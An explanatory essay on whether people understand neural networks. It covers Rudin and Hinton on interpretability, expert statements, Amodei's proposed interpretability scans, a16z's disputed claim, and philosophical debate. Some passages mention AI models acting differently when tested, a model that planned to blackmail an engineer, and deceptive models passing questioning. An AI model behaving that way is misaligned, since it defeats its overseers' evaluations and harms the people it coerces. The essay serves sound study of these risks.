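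Rudin's other examples are easier to check. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners asked entrants to predict who would default on a loan. According to Rudin's statement to US senators, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, the organisers didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it. Her team built an interpretable model anyway, which combined ten small scores into a final score. It was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 73% for the best black box, according to her slides (*What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*). The difference is tiny, but even a tie would have shown that an interpretable model could match a black box on this task.

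She also compares COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a model that has three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

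In August 2026, Rudin explained in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* why simple models can do so well. Whether someone will repay a loan or commit a crime is very uncertain, and such noisy data can't support a complicated model. Many quite different models then fit about equally well, and some of them are usually simple. Statisticians call this collection of good models a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under fairly general conditions, noise in the data allows simple models to perform as well as complex ones.

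This argument applies to data that fit in a spreadsheet. For images, speech and language, Rudin accepts that very complex models do better. She still thinks people can make many image networks interpretable, and in her statement to the senators she describes one that identifies birds. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of typical clay-coloured sparrows and of other species, scores each comparison and adds up the scores. But she told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because researchers don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. She and Hinton disagree less than their slogans suggest, since his examples are mostly about perception and hers are mostly about tables of facts.

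### Explanations that are wrong

Rudin would probably agree with Hinton that a law requiring only an explanation is bad. An explanation that imitates a black box can't match it perfectly, or people could use the imitation instead. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

A model that closely imitates another model's answers can still explain them wrongly. Suppose a parole score uses only age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the available data. A second model could imitate the score quite well by using race. If that model were used to explain the score, a defendant could be told that his score was high because he was Black, although the score never used race. Rudin accuses the news organisation ProPublica of making a mistake like this about COMPAS. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness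 in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula and found that it did not necessarily depend on race once they allowed for age more flexibly. They couldn't confirm this because the company keeps the formula secret.

Explanations of image networks are often maps showing which parts of a picture mattered most. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so a user can see which parts of the photograph the network used but not how it used them.

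This is awkward for anyone who wants to use explanations to catch mistakes. The machine-learning researcher Rayid Ghani told Built In that explanations are most useful for predictions that nobody can check by looking, because they help people separate good predictions from bad ones. But he added that people often can't tell whether the explanation is correct either.

### Seventy-five per cent of forms with a mistake

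Rudin's third complaint is that opaque models make it hard to spot errors in their input data. COMPAS uses 137 answers from a questionnaire, which staff enter by hand. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%, compared with about 3% for a form with three answers.

The 1% is an assumption, and many mistakes will be too small to change a decision. But Rudin reports that the prisoner Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Rudin and colleagues mention other people who received scores based on incorrect criminal records and had no way to get them corrected after the decision.

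The 75% comes from the length of the form, though, and would be the same if the company published its formula. Publishing it would make mistakes easier to find, since a defendant could redo the sum. In at least one case, a mistake in a different kind of score contributed to the release of someone who committed a murder while on bail. Rudin and her colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes have happened even with transparent scores.

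COMPAS is also a poor example of the kind of black box Hinton was talking about, because it isn't a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks from its documentation that people could understand it if they were allowed to see it. Error Statistics raises the same doubt about several of her examples, where the problem seems to be commercial secrecy. A law could end that secrecy without requiring anyone to explain a network with a billion weights.

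Rudin's strongest argument against judging a score only by its accuracy may be that the score can leave out relevant information. COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to factor in themselves. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already covers it, and she couldn't discover the omission from the score's success rate, however high.

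Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. Under this rule, Hinton's AI surgeon would be legal unless somebody built an interpretable one that also cured 90% of patients. But the company would have to show that it had looked for one, and Rudin thinks many companies don't. She also suggests a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

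### What doctors should insist on

Medical ethicists have had much the same argument. The philosopher Alex John London wrote in 2019 that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. Like Wang, he pointed to existing medicine, noting that doctors have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works. Patients may well agree with him. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

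Hatherley and his colleagues think London is too quick to assume that an accurate system will make patients healthier. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, particularly if they are experts themselves and have seen it make a mistake. Some pathologists in one study wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves, and one said the AI didn't have to be very accurate. In such cases, a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could do patients more good. Hatherley's group doesn't want to ban black boxes, and says it will often be uncertain in advance which kind of system will help more.

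This objection mostly doesn't apply to Hinton's surgeon example, because a cure rate already measures what happens to patients. A system that reads scans is measured by its accuracy instead, and somebody still has to act on its answer. David Naylor, a physician and former president of the University of Toronto who wrote about medical AI alongside Hinton, told the university that most of these technologies are diagnostic tests or predictive scores. So the example makes the case for accuracy look stronger than it is for most medical AI.

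Other researchers would drop the demand for explanations and insist on better trials. In *Science* in 2021, Babic and colleagues called after-the-fact explanations "fool's gold" and wanted regulators to rely more on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar case in a *Lancet* journal that year, pointing out that doctors trust acetaminophen because of many randomised trials, despite competing explanations of how it works. Error Statistics quotes both papers.

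Their position is close to Hinton's, but it sets a heavier burden of proof. Naylor wanted careful validation, but he thought it unreasonable to test diagnostic AI in the same way as other treatments, and he listed the belief "that we need randomized trials for everything" among the forces slowing adoption. If regulators give up on explanations, they have little besides test results to rely on, which seems a good reason to make the tests demanding.

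### Do his later warnings contradict this?

Hinton's view of how well people understand large networks has hardly changed. In 2018 he thought people couldn't give simple explanations of what these networks do, and he said much the same to "60 Minutes" in 2023. But he meant the earlier remark to reassure regulators, and by the time of the later ones he was warning the public about AI. It is fair to ask why failing to understand an AI system should be acceptable in surgery but worrying in a chatbot.

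One possible answer is that testing is enough for a narrow tool but not for a system that may act differently outside the test. An AI surgeon does one job, so testers can try it on many patients like those it will treat later and count how many recover. If it starts to fail, the hospital will see that in its records. A general-purpose AI agent will meet situations that no tester thought of, and if it can also recognise a test, it may behave well only while somebody is checking. Good test results are then weaker evidence of what it will do later, and knowing how it works becomes more valuable.

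This answer fits what Hinton has said, but he doesn't appear to have given it himself or publicly compared his 2018 position with his later warnings. He comes closest in his interviews with Nicholas Thompson. In May 2024, a year after leaving Google, he still wanted to judge AI by comparing its results with people's. He told Thompson, in the interview published by Digital Watch, that a network trained on old white men's decisions about mortgages for young Black women will pick up their bias. But engineers can freeze the network's weights and measure its bias, which they can't easily do with people, because people notice the examiner and behave differently. He called this "the Volkswagen effect", presumably after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests. He also complained that the public would reject self-driving cars that killed only half as many people as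 ordinary cars.

Later in the same interview he warned that an AI agent would find it useful to get more control, whatever its original goal. He didn't connect the two remarks, but the second complicates the first. Freezing a network's weights stops it from learning during an examination, but it could still respond differently to anything that looks like an examination, which would be a Volkswagen effect of its own.

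In July 2025, again talking to Thompson, Hinton returned to the model that had planned to blackmail an engineer. "It wasn't trained to do that," he said, according to Digital Watch. The model's behavior surprised the people who had built it. A good understanding of its workings might have prevented that surprise, but they discovered the behavior by testing the model. In September 2026, Hinton told *The Atlantic* that he wanted governments to have independent evaluators test AI systems, which is much closer to his 2018 advice than to a legal duty to explain.

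## Who in the field agrees that the systems are not understood?

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have said much the same thing as Hinton, and so have the heads of large AI companies. Gary Marcus responded directly to Hinton's "60 Minutes" interview, but hardly any of the others were replying to him. Most were describing their own work or correcting somebody else, so their statements are separate evidence.

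### Researchers who look inside networks

In 2024 Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had done early work on methods for finding interpretable patterns in a model's activations, said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes him. The website is not a neutral source, since it accompanies a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. But Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, "strongly seconded" Gao's statement, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

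Nanda was more careful in a longer interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He described his team's job as trying to understand "mysterious black boxes", but also said that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". Both descriptions are reasonable, since researchers can inspect the numbers inside a network but mostly don't know what they mean. Nanda called his field an attempt at "the biology of AI" and, like Hinton, compared training with evolution. He said that neither process selects for things people can understand, yet biologists have learned an enormous amount. He accepted that networks might be too complex for people ever to understand fully.

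Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares developing them to gardening. Somebody can plant a tomato seed, water it and pull up the weeds, he told Quanta Magazine in *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" He is right that looking after something as it grows doesn't teach you how it works. But the comparison understates how much influence people have, because a tomato seed already contains the instructions for a tomato plant, while an untrained network gets nearly everything from data that people choose. Wattenberg does think the field is "well ahead of where we were five years ago".

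Nanda and Wattenberg also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, several universities and a number of independent groups. The paper sets out a long list of unsolved problems and argues that the field must solve many of them before it can deliver most of the benefits people hope for. Some of the contributors work for competing companies, and all of them would presumably have liked to report that the work was nearly finished.

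This is a small field, however, and its members read and comment on each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views separately. Wattenberg, for example, gave feedback on a draft of the best-known essay on the subject, by the head of Anthropic.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Nicholas Thompson in May 2024 that the company had not solved interpretability for its own models.

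If Anyone Builds It also counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who acknowledged in 2025 that the field does not understand current AI. His comments to Scott Pelley on "60 Minutes" that April were milder. He said his company has theories about what its systems will be able to do, but that nobody programs in what they learn from the data during training. That matches Hinton's account of what people design, but leaves open how much researchers can find out after training.

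Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been the most outspoken of the three. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes his guess that people understand perhaps 3% of how neural networks work. In a long essay published in April 2025, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be alarmed.

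Amodei makes nearly the same claim as Hinton, with the same qualification. When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. He used his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built". In a footnote he listed other things people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes, human evolution and the development of the brain. He doesn't mention Hinton, who had used evolution and the brain to make the same point to Pelley.

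Amodei also called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That seems too strong, since doctors have long used lithium with similarly little understanding of how it works. His better point, which Hinton also makes, is that ordinary software differs from AI systems because somebody wrote every feature of it.

### Amodei's argument and his deadline

Amodei thinks developers need to see inside models because they can't rely on questioning them. A model that had learned to deceive people might give all the right answers in a test. He compares asking a model questions to test for deceit to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is unreliable. Evidence from inside the model could settle whether it is deceptive, or at least improve on theoretical arguments about what training might produce.

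Amodei wrote in 2025 that there was no solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people to gain power, and he had some sympathy with those who found the theoretical case unconvincing. He thought the debate had become so polarised partly because neither side could look inside a model and show that the other was wrong.

He also gave more ordinary examples. Developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. Lenders can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. And biologists may not learn much about proteins from a model that predicts their structures well.

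He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find most of a model's serious faults, including any tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan the model, retrain it to correct what they found and scan it again, as a doctor might check whether a drug is shrinking a tumour. In a footnote he added that developers shouldn't train a model directly on the scan results, because training would then favour models that look healthy on the scan, whether or not they are. Even using the results to guide repeated rounds of retraining would gradually make the scan less reliable as an independent check.

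Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this stage within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

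The deadline for that goal is at least three years earlier than the date he was willing to bet on. Detecting most problems may be a little easier than building the full scan, though the two sound very similar. As of December 2026, Anthropic has about thirteen months left if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and a few weeks if it means by the start.

Amodei didn't ask governments to require these scans. He wrote that the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should tell companies to do. He wanted companies to disclose how they test their models. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, because he thought they could give the United States a lead of a year or two, and it could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. Hinton had also opposed a legal duty to explain AI, but his reason was that simple explanations might not exist. Amodei thinks researchers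 can probably find what they need, given time.

To support this, he cited Anthropic's discovery of more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name. He believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. This happens to match his earlier guess, but it doesn't measure understanding, because someone could name every concept in a model without knowing how the model uses any of them.

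Yudkowsky and Soares give a much lower figure. They say interpretability researchers understand language models less than a thousandth as well as the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, understood their program. Those builders could have said exactly what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they didn't calculate the figure. Understanding has no unit, so neither figure can be right or wrong in the way a measurement can, and the gap between them mostly reflects how much each side would want to know before it was satisfied.

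### A survey and an international report

Quotations are a poor guide to how common a view is, because they are selected. The best survey evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), for which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people in October 2023. All of them had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and about 15% of those invited took part.

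For one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand. Most thought this was unlikely, and only 20% gave it better than even odds.

The result fits what Gao and Amodei say, but the question was about users and explanations that come from the AI itself. A respondent could expect specialists to understand a model by 2028 and still expect its users to get unreliable explanations from it. The answers were also forecasts, made before Anthropic found those 30 million features, and the period they cover has more than a year left. The survey is good evidence that, in late 2023, AI researchers in general didn't expect a quick solution, but it doesn't show how many would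 have agreed with Hinton's wording.

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that people still understand the inner workings of general-purpose models poorly. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. Governments from some 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel, so the report isn't the work of one company or campaign. It is less independent of Hinton than the other statements, though, because he was a senior adviser on the first edition.

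### Andreessen Horowitz and the "resolved" black box

In November 2023 a group led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to President Joe Biden that AI systems are understood. Biden had signed an executive order on AI a few days earlier, and some investors and programmers feared that it would restrict open-source AI, by which they meant models that anyone can download and modify. In *Open Source AI*, a blog post published on 3 November, one of the signatories, McNamara (2023), described the letter's purpose, complained about the order's "broad definitions" and argued that openness makes AI more secure.

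The letter's signatories also wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often raise the black box problem, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. They didn't specify the advancements. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the letter, as did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others.

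Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, repeated the claim on 6 December in evidence to a US Senate forum on AI risk, telling senators that advances by the industry "have now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). The firm gave the UK Parliament the same assurance it had given Biden, in written evidence to a House of Lords committee whose inquiry had opened in July 2023 (UK Parliament, *Large language models*). In that submission, also titled *Large Language Models*, the firm warned that "overbearing regulations" could cost the West its lead over China.

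Casado told the senators that open-source software is safe because thousands or even millions of people read each line and look for flaws. This makes sense for ordinary programs, but nobody can find a flaw in a large neural network by reading its weights. Publishing a model would expose its faults this way only if somebody had solved the black-box problem, so Casado's argument depended on the claim that somebody had.

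He could have made the weaker but true argument that publishing weights helps people who are trying to understand neural networks, since academics can't study a model's activations without its weights. But he would have had to admit that the black box problem still needs work, which would have been less reassuring to a senator.

Within months, in February 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten commented that "No AI researcher would support this claim", in an item that survives on the archive page *A16Z*. The comment was not quite right, since LeCun had signed a letter containing the claim. But signing a group letter is weak evidence of believing every sentence in it, as Carmack soon made clear.

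Carmack admitted that he "hadn't proofread" the letter. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" but added that the subject didn't matter much to him. Casado conceded, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out both admissions on X in June 2024. Nanda said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation".

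Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the original claim with either of the governments that had received it.

It is unclear where the idea came from. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, partly blamed the way Anthropic promotes its research, writing that its announcements seemed to have led to at least one policy memo claiming that interpretability had been solved. The timing suggests a possible connection, because Anthropic announced a promising method in October 2023, a month before the letter. But Anthropic had demonstrated the method on a small network with a single layer. Even if the signatories had this result in mind, their claim went far beyond it.

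One reader replied to Casper that this was unfair because Anthropic's researchers had always been clear that much remained to be done. Casper called the point "basically fair" but still thought that headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers use to pick out features.) A politician who reads "interpretable features" could easily conclude that the model is now interpretable, when the researchers mean that they can name some of its parts.

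### Who gains from which answer?

Andreessen Horowitz had an obvious interest in saying the problem was solved. Its *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) describes the firm as a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers. If nobody understands what is in a model, governments have a reason to be cautious about letting companies publish its weights, because no company can recall them afterwards. The firm also gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund for candidates friendly to the AI industry, according to Astral Codex Ten. In July 2026 it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in an open letter urging Washington not to crack down on downloadable models, as The Next Web reported in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

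The AI companies' interests are more mixed. Admitting ignorance puts off some customers, and Amodei says that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work in finance. But admitting ignorance may also make the product sound impressive and help to attract researchers who want a hard problem. Anthropic stands to gain most if people believe both that nobody understands these systems yet and that Anthropic is making progress. Amodei said openly that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and he told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in interpretability too.

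Casper criticized the optimistic half of this combination. Before Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, he listed ten things the paper might achieve, and he later judged that it had achieved three. He began to wonder whether "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look responsible without making its products much safer, explained the research better than practical safety did. He accepted that models are poorly understood and, if anything, thought Anthropic overstated how well they were understood.

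Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop building ever more capable AI, and their case would be weaker if researchers could read a model's intentions. That is a good reason to distrust their guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. But they say they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, which suggests they want the problem solved. Interpretability researchers have a stake as well, since an unsolved problem helps justify their jobs, though visible progress does too.

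Carmack's and Casado's concessions are hard to explain by self-interest, since both had publicly endorsed the claim that the problem was solved and both wanted lighter regulation. People with very different interests therefore agree that large models are still poorly understood. They agree much less about the pace of progress. Amodei would bet on a reliable scan by 2035, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability will ever catch up at its current speed, because each new generation of models is so much more complex than the last.

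## Is it a mistake to say that nobody understands neural networks?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argue that, contrary to Hinton, Gao and Amodei, people do know how these networks work. They call claiming otherwise "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". In their subtitle, they call the mistake mysterianism, the idea that people can never understand the human mind. They object to applying that idea to a machine that people designed and built.

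Hinton usually says that people don't understand exactly how large networks do things, which leaves open whether they could. He came closer to the mysterian view that they can't in 2024, when he said that some of a network's decisions may have no simple explanation.

### What the builders know

Guest and colleagues list three things that people know about a neural network: its structure, because they designed it; what it is for; and the function it is supposed to approximate, meaning which outputs should go with which inputs. Hinton knew all three about his family-tree network before he trained it, since he had chosen the layers, set the task and written out the 104 facts.

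They also compare networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. It uses the same S-shaped curve that Hinton and his co-authors gave each unit in 1986. Statisticians don't find this method mysterious. If people understand one such unit, Guest and colleagues ask, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?"

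On this account, the part people don't understand is the data stored inside the model. Similarly, someone who wants to learn from a library with a searchable digital copy should study the documents, not the paper or the search software. Proponents of this account also think the amount of data is what has changed, from nine thousand data points in 1988 to nearly everything people have put on the internet.

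Their remaining argument is that people can understand a system that surprises them. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings so erratically that nobody can predict its path for long. Physicists can still write down its equations, and it would be odd to say that they don't understand it. All computing systems sometimes behave in ways people can't predict or control, so chatbots are not unusual in this respect. Guest and colleagues conclude that "understanding" isn't a technical term in these discussions, and that people use it loosely to sell AI "through mystification".

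Much of this is right. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a milder version of the same point, that it is wrong to call neural networks literally black boxes when their builders know so much about the architecture. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a 2023 passage in which Anthropic's researchers said they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not "why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see". The point about the pendulum is also fair, since failing to predict a chatbot's next sentence doesn't show that anyone has misunderstood it.

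The objection that this claim mystifies AI is weaker. Some companies do gain from sounding mysterious, but the claim can help them sell products and still be true. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that "we hardly understand how it works" to argue for more research. Hinton mostly makes the claim when warning that AI is dangerous.

### How many moves ahead does it look?

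Alon Zakai, whose fields are computer science and neuroscience, replied in June 2026 with a blog post, *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*. He accepts most of the preprint's list of what people know, but thinks it leaves out the middle, algorithmic level. He also discusses Hinton, whom the preprint's abstract doesn't mention. Neither of the two examples Zakai repeats from the preprint is in Hinton's words. He dismisses one of them, about "powerful digital minds that no one – not even their creators – can understand", as hype. But he thinks Hinton is "absolutely right" that neural networks are outside current expert understanding.

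The idea of a middle level comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (1982) using a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the register does and why. It adds prices, and Marr shows that addition is the right operation because only addition satisfies four rules: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order in which goods reach the cashier shouldn't change the total, paying for them in two piles shouldn't change it either, and returning an item should cancel its price.

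The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and which algorithm, or procedure, it uses to add them. Most registers use ordinary numerals, start with the last digits and carry when a sum exceeds 9. That procedure would not work with Roman numerals, so the choice of algorithm depends on the representation. The bottom level is the hardware that carries out the steps, such as wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm on completely different hardware.

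Marr thought a person had to understand a device at all three levels to understand it completely. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had listed four levels. With either count, knowing a device's purpose and hardware isn't enough to determine its algorithm.

Zakai shows why this matters with the example of an old-fashioned chess engine, which isn't mysterious because programmers wrote it by hand. Everyone knows that it tries to win, and anyone can inspect the computer it runs on. But if you had to play it for money, you would also want to know how many moves ahead it looks. If it looks three moves ahead, it will miss a threat that takes four, and you can plan around that. If it only looks up positions in a memorised list, you can play a few odd moves and wait for it to blunder.

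Both engines have the same purpose and might run on the same chip, so knowing either fact doesn't help you beat them. Even the source code would help only because you could search it for things like the depth of calculation. You could also find the depth by playing test games, since you can learn about an algorithm without looking inside it. Marr had made a similar observation about vision, that different algorithms for one task tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits.

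The programmer of a hand-written chess engine knows whether it memorises or calculates. When engineers train a neural network to play chess, they choose the arithmetic and give it examples, but they don't specify which method it should use, so somebody has to investigate the finished network to find out.

Language models raise the same problem. Zakai gave Claude a scene from a fantasy novel in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run. Claude summarized the scene correctly, although it had surely never seen that name. Perhaps it sorts words into parts of speech and treats a character's name as a blank that anything can fill, or perhaps it does something cruder. Someone can know that the model predicts tokens by multiplying and adding without knowing which of these it does.

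Zakai may even concede too much when he says that people understand networks at the top level. Marr's top level includes both the goal and the logic of the strategy for achieving it. The rules of shopping supply that logic for a cash register, but nobody can yet write down anything comparable for a model that writes poems after learning to predict text. Millière and Buckner say in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that staring at a model's learning objective, architecture or parameters won't reveal which abilities it has or how it does what it does.

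The function a network computes also differs from the one it is trained to approximate. The builders of Rudin's X-ray network knew which function they wanted, but didn't know that the network was relying on the word "portable".

Guest and colleagues do mention Marr. According to Zakai, they argue that nobody can find thoughts or feelings by looking at machinery, and as part of that argument they say that laws linking Marr's levels are "impossible in principle", even in engineered systems. Zakai agrees about feelings, but he is looking for algorithms. If Guest and colleagues mean algorithms as well, Hinton's small network is a counterexample, because Hinton looked at its weights and found that one unit encoded a person's generation.

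### From one unit to many

Three units are enough to show what changes when a network has more than one. A staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. A single unit can't compute this rule. Each input is 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down, and the unit has weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a bias *b*. The unit counts as on when its total input is above zero, which makes the output of the S-shaped curve greater than one half.

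With both switches down, the light must be off and the total is *b*, so *b* can't be above zero. With one switch up, the light must be on, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* are both positive. Adding them gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is zero or negative, the total with both switches up, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*, must also be positive, so the light stays on when it should go off, whatever the weights.

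A network with two hidden units and an output unit can detect when exactly one of two switches is up. The first hidden unit comes on when at least one switch is up, and the second comes on only when both are. The output unit comes on when the first hidden unit is on and the second is off. With different weights, the same three units can follow any of the 16 possible rules for two switches. The equation for each unit is the same in all 16 cases, so someone who knows only the equation has to look at the weights to tell which rule a given network follows.

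A person can read the weights of a three-unit network and work out what it does in a minute, so Guest and colleagues would be right to say that people understand all of it. Their argument fails for large networks because reading the weights is no longer a practical way to find out what the network does, even though all the weights are available.

Zakai makes the point with stronger mathematics. A large enough network with a hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function to any desired accuracy. If it also runs in a loop, as a chatbot does when it writes out its reasoning and reads it back, it can in principle carry out any algorithm a computer can. He uses this to answer the preprint's claim that networks "can only but provide correlations". A laptop can check a mathematical proof, and a network could in principle do the same.

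These theorems are about what some network could do in principle, with the right weights, and training may never find those weights. Zakai admits this, and says nobody knows whether training searches the whole range of possible algorithms. The theorems do show that nobody can rule out a clever algorithm in ChatGPT by pointing at the equation for a unit, but they don't show that ChatGPT contains one.

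He accepts that physicists understand a double pendulum, but he uses billiard balls as his own comparison. Physicists already knew how single particles move, but they learned something new when statistical mechanics explained how enormous numbers of them behave together. Marr used the same example, noting that nobody describes a bottle of gas by writing an equation for each particle, because temperature and pressure are properties of the gas as a whole.

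### Is the mystery only in the data?

Zakai finds it hard to follow the view that a network just stores data, and so may contain no algorithm worth looking for. Zakai replies that a network can't store everything it was shown, because there is far more training text than room in the weights. The network has to compress the text, and there are many ways to do that.

He borrows the writer Ted Chiang's example of a file containing a million sums with their answers. The best way to shrink the file is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and save a calculator program, which could also do sums that weren't in the file. A worse method might shrink the file without capturing those rules. Similarly, a chess network might judge positions by adding up the pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook, and so rate any two boards with the same pieces as equal, wherever the pieces stood.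 That is a very crude compression of many games, and a person who knew about it would know how to win.

This seems a good answer to the database comparison. People who use an ordinary database know its query language, because somebody designed it separately from the data. In a neural network, training produces both the contents and the method of looking them up. The data don't fully determine that method either. For example, bigger networks often play better chess than smaller ones trained on the same games. When Hinton trained his family-tree network twice on the same facts, the two versions didn't do equally well on the held-out questions.

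Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, grants the sceptics even more, agreeing that a language model is "just statistics" and even glorified autocomplete. But he says most people think of a statistic as one or two numbers, while a network contains billions of them that all affect each other. He compares the description to saying that rivers are just water, which he accepts but which tells him almost nothing about any given river.

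### Understanding the recipe instead

Another way to defend the idea that people understand neural networks is to point to the code that defines them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn in class how the code works. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and people's understanding of those is "massively more shallow".

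They think the difference is that people can only understand what they can describe briefly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules to avoid ever losing. Go would have 10^1600 games even if players considered only 100 moves at each of 800 turns. Advice that ruled out half of them would hardly help, since it would take more than 5,300 such halvings to get down to one game. People have long tried to reduce Go to instruction books, mostly without success.

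Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that do many human tasks to be even harder to compress, because much of what they learn is miscellaneous facts about the world. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song, facts that no principle generates. At the time, researchers could not easily shrink networks for a standard photo-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could read even the shrunken versions. They also cite Hinton's 2017 paper with Nicholas Frosst, on turning a network into a tree of simpler decisions, to show that even digit-reading networks are hard to compress into anything readable.

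They therefore recommend concentrating on the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the source of the data. Somebody who knows these can change them and build a network for another purpose. Somebody with only the finished weights can do little except run the network on the task it already does. (This has dated slightly, since people now download weights and train them further for new jobs, but they need the learning procedure to do so.)

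Hinton made the same distinction, between the learning algorithm and the trained network it produces, in the interview that CBS News transcribed. Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know feels they understand how processing in trained networks really works. On this point they agree with Hinton and disagree with Guest and her colleagues. They differ from Hinton on what to do next. He presents the trained network as what people don't understand, while they suggest that scientists will make more progress, at least for now, by asking how a network learns to work.

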